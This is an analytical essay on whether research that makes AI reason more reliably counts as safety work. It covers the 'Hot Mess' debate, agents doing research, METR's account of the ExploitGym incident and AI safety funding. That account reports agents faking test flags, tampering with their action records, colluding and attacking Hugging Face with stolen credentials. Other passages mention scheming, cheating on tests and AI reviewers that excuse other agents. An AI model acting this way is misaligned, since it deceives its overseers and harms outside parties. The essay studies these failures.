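They take all this as evidence that advanced AI's failures at complex work will look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. In a blog post about the paper, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

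### The argument over the result

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the Hot Mess paper's measure has little to do with what people usually mean by incoherence. It measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance and ignores how many errors the model makes. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Variance makes up at least 99.9 percent of its error, yet the model almost never fails, so calling it "incoherent" should not reassure anyone if its aims are bad.

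RobertM also thought the paper reported its results on model size selectively. In most experiments, larger models were about as coherent as smaller ones or more so. With Google's Gemma 3 models, the variance share fell as size increased on four of five groups of questions. The tiny models in the surface experiment were biased because they lacked ability, so their bias is weak evidence about a capable system with different goals.

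One of the paper's authors conceded several of these points in the comments on RobertM's post. They agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word, apologised for the hastily written blog post, and said the team had revised it. The revised post calls the relationship between intelligence and the variance share "inconsistent" and describes the finding about long tasks as the most robust.

The author kept the main claim, though. The author argued that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but make no real effort to control how it divides into bias and variance, so it is an open question which will dominate the remaining failures. The author also said that two of three kinds of evidence show smarter systems failing less consistently. One of the two is a survey in which five people ranked 60 entities, from animals to companies, by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. The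 survey deserves much less weight than the experiments.

Even the finding about length has a rival explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* suggests that, for many questions, a short plausible argument can support only one or two of the options, while a longer one can support more of them. If so, long attempts would vary more because of the questions, regardless of which model answered them. That would matter to someone using these results to make predictions about superintelligence, but less to someone delegating a long task today, because her agent's results will vary more either way.

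The tests also provide little evidence about scheming. A schemer that answers exam questions correctly while waiting for a better opportunity would show no error on GPQA. It would still fit the definition of bias, as the author replied, because it consistently produces an outcome its developers don't want. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the variance share combines failures with different causes and remedies.

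### More reliable at what?

In the budget example, lower variance helped the agent's owner because the agent was working toward what she wanted, a good estimate. Lower variance also makes an agent better at pursuing an aim its owner would reject. Even the researcher who argued for better metacognition accepted this objection.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote *The Hot Mess of AI*, has proposed a rough formula that shows why. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, he thinks the capability a system brings to an objective is about equal to its total capability times the fraction it applies coherently. A system that went from applying 30 percent of its capability coherently to applying 90 percent would become three times as effective at whatever it was trying to do.

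Whether that is a good trade depends on how often aims go wrong and how much harm results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent is given 1,000 jobs and pursues a bad aim in five of them. An unreliable agent succeeds in one of those five and has 100 accidents in the other jobs. A reliable agent succeeds in four of the five but has only 20 accidents. If a successful bad aim does 10 times as much harm as an accident, greater reliability cuts the total harm from 110 to 60. If it does 100 times as much harm, the total rises from 200 to 420. The two agents are equally harmful when a successful bad aim is about 27 times as bad as an accident.

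For ordinary office work, accidents probably make up most of this sum, and reliability helps. If one of the jobs is to align a superintelligence, a single success at the wrong aim could outweigh everything else. In a reply to RobertM, the paper's author wrote that a model with very low bias and more variance would be in a much better position, because any untrained goal it pursued would probably vary between copies and over time. Research that makes models more consistent could weaken that protection.

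Better reasoning also reduces some bias. A model that misunderstands a statistical method will make the same mistake every time until it learns the method correctly. But Hägele and colleagues point out that bias can also arise when developers reward something different from what they want. A model that learns perfectly to get that reward will still do the wrong thing. The researchers think this mismatch hardly mattered on their tasks, which have known answers, but they worry that where developers specify the reward badly, it will account for most of the error that remains as models become more capable.

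### Does more thinking keep a model to its rules?

A model with time to think may follow its instructions better and be harder to mislead. OpenAI pursued this idea in 2024 with deliberative alignment, a training method that teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. The company reported that its models became harder to jailbreak and refused fewer harmless requests. Robust reasoning helps safety here because a model that works out what the user is really asking for is less likely to be misled by the wording.

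When the developer's settings gave a model a larger reasoning budget, it became more accurate and usually a little more consistent. Hägele and colleagues suspect that it got better at correcting itself. But when a model happened to think for longer than usual about a question, its variance share rose by much more than a larger budget reduced it. So a supervisor shouldn't take an unusually long chain of thought as a sign of care, because it may mean that another attempt would have ended differently.

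Long jobs also give a model more time to drift from its instructions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, told two agents to explore a research question for 48 hours before they began writing, unless a second AI judged that they had explored enough. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents submitted papers that ran past the nine-page limit onto a tenth page, so a conference would have rejected them unread. The agents had the rules from the start and lost track of them without anyone trying to trick them.

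Reasoning can help a model recognize that an action breaks a rule, but the model must also care about following the rule. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes models that cheated on its tests even though their chains of thought showed they knew users didn't want this.

### Handing research to agents

Kirgis and colleagues were interested in more than rule-following. AI companies expect agents to take over much of AI research, but most tests of this give an agent a score to improve, and agents have done very well on such tasks. In one experiment they list, by Wen and colleagues, agents working in parallel improved a way of training a stronger model under a weaker model's supervision, and reportedly did better than humans in a limited comparison. This problem matters for alignment because people will be the weaker supervisors of superhuman AI, but the experiment was still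 one in which a program could score every attempt.

To test research without a score, Kirgis and colleagues invented what they call a shadow evaluation:

1. They found two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables stops resembling the data it knows.
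2. They gave an agent the question from each paper, without the authors' findings. It had six days, $3,000 worth of access to Claude Opus 4.8, extra computing power for experiments and full use of the internet.
3. The original authors graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

The authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personas a 2 and the one on tables a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had started from hypotheses much like the authors' own. But they dropped their best ideas after small, weak tests and then presented the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, wrote that the agent had concluded from a few unsuccessful signals that no useful signal existed, which he called "proof by example".

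Better error-finding alone wouldn't have fixed this. The agents could send their drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and in 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, including Nguyen's. It told the agent that negative results for six hand-designed statistics didn't show that nothing would work. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed to change the experiments. They also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The reviews mixed serious flaws with many small ones, and the agents gave them roughly equal weight.

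So the agents could get a correct diagnosis and still not act on it well. Arkoudas and Batzoglou had found something similar on a smaller scale: models rejected an inference presented by itself but used it in a proof. In research, though, fixing the error takes more than deleting a bad line, because someone has to decide that a week's work rests on the wrong data and start again.

The agents' aims seem to have been fine. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence turned against them. The agents' own final reviews rated the papers "Weak Reject". A supervisor who read that verdict would know not to rely on the work, which is a far better outcome than the convincing slop in Wentworth's story. But the agents gave too much weight to their most lenient outside review tool, which had recommended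 accepting early drafts, and they cited it in their final reports.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Another attempt at one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and agent software, failed in much the same ways. The AI reviewer's accuracy is also unclear, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

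The results support both sides of the dispute about safety and capabilities. Conceptual safety research needs the judgment that these agents lacked, so Demski's supporters can say that today's agents would waste a safety team's time on its hardest questions. Research that taught agents to recognise a dead end would help, but it would also help with ordinary AI research, which is what these agents failed at. Kirgis and colleagues say that a reviewer that reliably judged the quality of AI research could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. A safety researcher who built one would be giving AI companies something they badly want.

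The experiment also depended on graders who had already spent months on the same questions. A safety team with a plan for aligning superintelligence would have no such graders.

### Agents that understood and did it anyway

In July 2026, OpenAI gave many agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning.

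According to METR, the trouble usually began with agents whose tasks were unintentionally impossible, because some of the weaknesses couldn't be used to break in. Those agents looked for a way to cheat, and within hours they worked out how to produce the right flag without breaking into anything.

The agents could have submitted the flag and passed. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI hadn't included that check. So the agents spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, including by tampering with the records of their actions. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, more than to find answers.

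A false belief therefore led to the attack. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of METR's findings suggested that a simple test could have shown the agents that they didn't need to disguise anything. Another reader defended the agents' inference, because the published version of the scoring program does penalise flags that agents get by other means. The agents had good evidence for their belief, but they were wrong about OpenAI's version.

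If the agents had reasoned perfectly and found out that nobody would check, they would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face, but they would have submitted false solutions and passed. OpenAI might then have recorded a higher score without noticing anything wrong. If the agents had instead kept their false belief but wanted to do what OpenAI intended, an agent with an impossible task would have reported that it was impossible, however the scorer worked.

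That makes faulty aims the better explanation. METR found that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the research into cheating would be useful to many of them, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent soon took part. One that refused, quoted by a reader, recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it, so an agent could reach the right conclusion in that situation. Most of the others also understood the problem but took part anyway.

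The incident also shows a robustness problem that single-user tests would miss. The agents took instructions from strangers on the message board. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents to risk failing their own tasks for the group's benefit, sometimes under heavy pressure. Safety training that teaches a model to resist a manipulative user may not prepare it to resist persuasion by many copies of itself.

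Communication also changes what we can infer from the variance share. Hägele and colleagues measured whether separate attempts go wrong in the same way. If 1,200 agents never communicate, their odd ideas mostly stay separate. On the message board, one agent's belief could spread to hundreds, and the result was a sustained group effort that looked nothing like a distracted plant operator. The incident does fit the team's more careful conclusion that developers should worry relatively more about models that exploit badly specified rewards, since the agents were trying to get a passing score, which is what tests reward.

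It is also some evidence that unreliability limited the damage. METR reports that the agents' coordination sometimes broke down into conflict, and that several seem to have crashed their own machines in failed experiments. By 13 July, the end of the period METR examined, they still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer. Agents with the same aims and better reasoning might have found one, or might have realised sooner that they didn't need one.

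METR's account is incomplete. OpenAI chose the dates and could redact anything that wasn't public, and the investigation covered only seven questions that METR and OpenAI had agreed on. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved, an internal one that OpenAI had shut down, and they didn't examine how training had produced such behaviour. Flawed training may therefore have given the agents both their aims and their habit of explaining away what they knew. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, writes that the agents wanted to fool a program and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. That makes the incident a poor example of scheming against humans, although it still affected Hugging Face.

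### When AI checks AI

The three investigators delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable", because they had six days to study records far too long for them to read. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack.

A footnote in the report, quoted by a reader in the LessWrong discussion, describes what could go wrong. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to a private Hugging Face project, with an innocent-sounding description. The AI that analysed the record didn't clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked another AI to review the case, and it said the first may have made the behaviour sound more worrying than it was, since other agents had approved the change. METR saw no evidence that either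 AI had understated the deception on purpose.

A second opinion works well for catching careless mistakes when those mistakes are random. Here both opinions leaned the same way, as every run did in the budget example. A model that reasons more reliably would misread fewer records by accident, but its owner could still miss a tendency to excuse other agents if both opinions shared it.

Several readers asked why METR hadn't also used models from other developers. That would probably help, because a different company's model may not share the same leaning. It would help less if the models are similar, and Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

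## Who funds this work as safety research, and on what grounds?

Funders have to decide whether research on reasoning counts as safety work before anyone has measured its effect on total risk. Logical induction, a theory that predates today's chatbots, is one example of why this is hard.

### Logical induction

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the theory of AI safety, published *Logical Induction*, a paper about uncertainty that calculation could remove. For example, anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic can in principle work out the quadrillionth digit of pi, but until they do, it makes sense to give each of the ten possible digits a chance of about 10 percent. Ordinary probability theory can't describe this doubt because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

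The paper presents "a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to every logical statement" in a formal language and refines them over time, as quoted in *Logical induction incomplete*. The algorithm works like a market. It sets a price between $0 and $1 for each statement, and computer programs trade at those prices. The prices must prevent any reasonably fast program from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

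Suppose the algorithm priced A at 30 cents and "both A and B" at 40 cents, as the inconsistent forecaster did earlier. If it never corrected these prices, a program could collect 10 cents a day forever, so it must eventually correct them. By similar reasoning, Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the probabilities converge, that they obey the laws of probability in the long run, and that the algorithm learns to assign high probability to true statements that follow a pattern before it can prove each one.

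The guarantees are of little use for judging the algorithm's performance on any particular day, because it may make any finite number of mistakes first. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. MIRI still considered this safety research because it thought people would need a theory of good reasoning to justifiably trust an AI much more capable than themselves. Such a theory can help even if nobody runs the algorithm.

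Demski would like to use logical induction more directly. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, he calls it a plausible formal sketch of how to reason well, even about philosophy, and notes that today's reasoning models have no comparable guarantees. He finds it plausible that its ideas could improve modern AI and that someone should try. But he adds in a footnote that a number of people he knows have long seen this as a risk, because they think the insights would speed up capabilities and do more harm than good.

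While logical induction was impractical, it could hardly speed up AI progress. The worry is that it could if somebody makes it practical, and AI may now be helping with that. *What comes with cheap math* describes new research on logical induction, most of it done with Claude Opus 4.8. The author couldn't say whether this was faster than working the old way, but felt that the model had passed "some sort of tipping point". One aim is to use logical induction to model how AI improves over time, which might help people predict AI progress or speed it up.

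### What Open Philanthropy asked for

In early 2025, Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for technical safety research. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months. It was especially concerned about AI systems accidentally developing goals that conflict with those of their developers and users, according to its *Request for Proposals* (2025). It listed 21 research areas, and none of them was about making models reason better in general.

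The researcher from the opening case, who trains a model to flag circular steps in proofs, would have had to fit her project into one of these areas. The area on jailbreaks would have excluded it because, according to the detailed guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), applicants had to study models that competently pursue a bad goal, not models that hallucinate or make a mistake. Open Philanthropy explained that it expected "incompetent failures to resolve over time" as developers make their models more capable. Ren and colleagues make the same argument about problems that scaling will solve.

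She would have had a better chance in an area about the people who grade AI's work. Open Philanthropy wanted research on models that learn to exploit graders' mistakes, and it mentioned the danger of subtly false output, which is very close to slop. It preferred studies in which terrible work still gets high ratings. One of its example projects was to develop ways of correcting graders' mistakes that still work after a model has trained against them. She would therefore have had to show that circular proofs fool people and that her model helps them notice, not just that it scores better in mathematics.

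Open Philanthropy did treat better reasoning as directly relevant in another area, preventing a model's worst behaviour. It named deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training a model to reason about its safety rules, as one of three promising lines of work in that area. So it was willing to fund better reasoning if that stopped a model from breaking its developers' rules, but it was less interested in stopping a model from being wrong.

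The guide has no general test for capability side effects. The closest is in its "externalizing reasoning" area, which covers getting small models to do more of their thinking in readable text. Proposals in this area had to "push further toward externalized reasoning than commercial researchers are already incentivized to do" and widen the gap between how well a model performs with written reasoning and without it.

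This tests whether companies would have done the work anyway, but not whether the work makes AI more capable. Suppose a model correctly answers 70 of 100 questions when it can write out its reasoning and 20 when it can't, a gap of 50. One project lowers the 20 to 10, which widens the gap to 60. Another raises the 70 to 85, which widens it to 65. Only the second project makes the model more capable, and it widens the gap more. Open Philanthropy also wanted the model to be very weak without written reasoning, which favours the first project, but it set no limit on how strong the model could become when it could write out its reasoning.

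The guide even presents one capability gain as a benefit. It suggests that researchers might use their understanding of a model's internals to find and remove "noise" that holds the model back, which would help reveal its full abilities in safety tests. It says strong versions of this could serve as "transparent, understandable post-training capability augmentation".

Logical induction would probably have struggled to get funding from Open Philanthropy, which set a high bar for foundational research on agency and intelligence because it thought the topic had been more intellectually appealing than tractable. Open Philanthropy doubted that this kind of theory would achieve much, whereas people who feared applying logical induction thought it might work too well.

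These rules are more than a year old and may change. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a page for prospective research fellows, says that fellows at the funder may help write a section of a future call.

### Other funders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs the Alignment Project with other governments, companies and charities. AISI's *Our priority research areas* includes two questions: how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, even if the systems attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. A model's honest mistake in a proof doesn't obviously fall under either question.

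The project's list of topics is broader, though. According to *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, many of its alignment questions are about scalable oversight and debate, and a proof checker could contribute to both. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* also lists "methods for post-training and elicitation", which would cover most ways of teaching a finished model to catch errors.

AISI's *How to apply* (2025) lists five criteria: whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team and its resources are likely to deliver. None of them covers whether the research would make AI more capable. Applicants had to consider "potential risks and mitigation strategies", but this was part of the feasibility criterion, so it seems to mean risks to the project itself. Each funder in the group could also score applications by its own criteria, so some may have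 asked about side effects.

Some of those funders are AI companies. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, reports that OpenAI committed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also gave support. OpenAI's commitment equals about a fifth of the £27 million awarded in the first round, in which grants averaged £450,000 per project. According to the current home page of AISI's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

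Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, issued *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, which offered grants of up to $1 million, or from $1 million to more than $5 million, for projects lasting one to three years. It sought research that improves the "understanding, prediction, and control of risks from frontier AI systems". A study of when models reason badly would fit that description well, but it is less clear that a project to make them reason better would.

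Redwood Research's project on conceptual reasoning goes further than any of these calls because it aims to make models better at reasoning about subjects such as theoretical alignment and overall AI safety strategy. The MATS page about the project doesn't list a funder. Redwood's collaboration with Anthropic could bring the results to a safety team that needs them. The collaboration also means that a company building some of the most capable models is among the first to learn how to improve them further.

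### What experts would pay for

A funder could also ask experts. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of "AI reliability and security" research, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. They rated only the areas they knew, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Importance measured agreement that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). Tractability measured agreement that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages, for a maximum score of 25.

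| Rank | Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 12 | Understanding how language models reason, and their limits | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 |
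| 15 | Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |

Nine of the top 15 areas emphasise evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, while traditional machine learning theory ranked near the bottom. The area on reasoning had the highest possible importance rating, but respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much there.

Its twelfth place is fragile. O'Brien and colleagues say the top 15 includes only areas that averaged at least 4 on both questions, which would exclude this one. Only three people rated its importance, and if one had answered 4 instead of 5, its score would have dropped to about 16.3, below the area in fifteenth place. They advise reading the results as a rough guide.

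The area also covers understanding how models reason, which someone could consider very important without wanting models to reason better. The survey had no separate question about side effects. A careful respondent might have allowed for them when rating importance, but an area that would reduce one danger and bring another closer could still receive the top rating.

One respondent, commenting on the top-ranked area, worried that better forecasts of new abilities would also help people develop dual-use AI, which could offset the safety benefits. The respondent suggested giving independent and academic researchers access to the most advanced models. So even research that only predicts what AI will do can raise the same dispute as research on reasoning.

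### Why the safety label spreads

Ren and colleagues think money and reputation help explain why so much capability work is labeled as safety. Some researchers describe their work as safety research to appeal to grantmakers. Companies can advertise a bigger model as progress on safety because it scores higher on safety benchmarks. Other people are sincerely mistaken, because it is easy to find a plausible argument that almost any improvement makes AI safer.

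Ren and colleagues use the word "alignment" to illustrate the problem in their paper on safetywashing. Many alignment benchmarks measure how much people like a model's answers. Among the chat models in the study, scores on one such benchmark, MT-Bench, had a 78.7 percent correlation with general capability. The correlation was 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. People generally prefer a more capable assistant, so training a model to please them tends to make it more capable. A funder who paid for "alignment" and judged success by such a score could be paying for capability even if no one had misled them.

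A correlation can't show whether researchers chose a label to get a grant or made a sincere mistake, and the two problems have different remedies. A stricter funding rule might discourage people who choose a label to get a grant. It would do less about sincere mistakes, because those researchers would believe they met the rule, so they need a measurement that could prove them wrong.

People who defend commercially useful safety research reply that a safety method only helps if people use it. Lightman and colleagues made this argument for process supervision, which also improved accuracy. Demski wants a more coherent alternative to today's reasoning models, and wants developers to adopt it widely. Funders seem to agree to some extent. AISI asked applicants to *The Alignment Project* to consider industry needs, and its application guidance offers venture capital to "accelerate commercial alignment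 solutions". Open Philanthropy invited entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, but preferred ones that might compete with current methods on computing costs.

This is a good reason to make safe methods cheap, but a weaker reason for a charity to pay for them, because a company that expects to profit from a method can fund it. A grant makes the most difference when companies would use a method but wouldn't develop it, perhaps because the benefits are too distant or would go mostly to others. That may be true of methods that improve judgement about alignment plans, but it probably isn't true of methods that reduce errors in ordinary software.

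### What a funder can do

A cautious funder could pay only for measurement, to avoid funding years of work that turns out to be mostly capabilities work. For instance, a grant could cover the controlled comparison still missing from this dispute, which would test how reliability training affects a model's skill at checking arguments, deceiving people and doing AI research.

But measuring slop doesn't reduce it, and measurement has side effects. Someone has to develop a training method before anyone can test it, and a good public test shows companies what to improve. Keeping the questions private helps less when developers can write thousands of similar ones, as they can with ACCoRD.

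Another option is to fund only work that companies neglect, as Redwood tries to do. This avoids paying for progress that would have come anyway, but the funder has to predict what companies will neglect, and that prediction could be wrong within months. A less obvious drawback is that the funder of neglected work is responsible for nearly all of its effect, including any harm. It could do harm, for instance, if training models to judge philosophical arguments also made them better at choosing AI experiments.

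The funder could instead support research on the condition that nobody publishes it. Demski writes that most research in this field is dual-use, and that people should therefore keep it secret or disclose it carefully. One of his colleagues worried that future AI systems, which may not be aligned, will read whatever safety researchers publish today. Secrecy keeps a method from companies and those systems for a while.

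Withholding a method also keeps it from the people it should help and from outsiders who might find mistakes in it. A project that planned not to publish would have done badly at AISI, which asked applicants how they would share their findings. In mathematics, DeepSeek's publication shows that secrecy might have achieved little by late 2025. Redwood's early release of its argument data to vetted researchers is a compromise, but it works only as long as those researchers keep the data to themselves.

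A funder could combine these options by paying for a small unpublished trial, asking for the controlled comparison, and deciding on further money and publication once the results are in. This wouldn't require a new kind of grant. AISI pays its researchers monthly, after they report on agreed milestones. For its most speculative area, Open Philanthropy offered planning grants of three to six months that could occasionally pay for a small pilot. The funder would still need to decide what result is good enough, which depends on how much AI speeds up safety work, as the timing calculation showed.

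Someone who agrees with Wentworth that disaster is more likely to come through slop than through scheming, and who expects dangerous AI soon, might prefer to fund reliability research of every kind. Funders then wouldn't have to guess which projects will help, and they would be less likely to miss a method that turns out to matter. Critics fear this option most. Much of the money would probably go to mathematics and programming, where progress is easiest to demonstrate and companies already spend heavily. Researchers would also have a strong reason to describe ordinary capability work as reliability research.

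Finally, a funder could decline to support any of this research and fund monitoring and evaluation instead, which the experts in the survey rated more highly. That makes sense if the funder accepts the critic's claim that the research brings the danger a day closer for every day it gains for safety. Little is lost if companies will make reasoning reliable on their own, but if they neglect conceptual reasoning, as Cooper and colleagues suspect, the work may come too late for the people who need it. The funder would also lose its influence over how researchers do the work, and some of them would take their ideas to an AI company, which might not ask them to measure the side effects.
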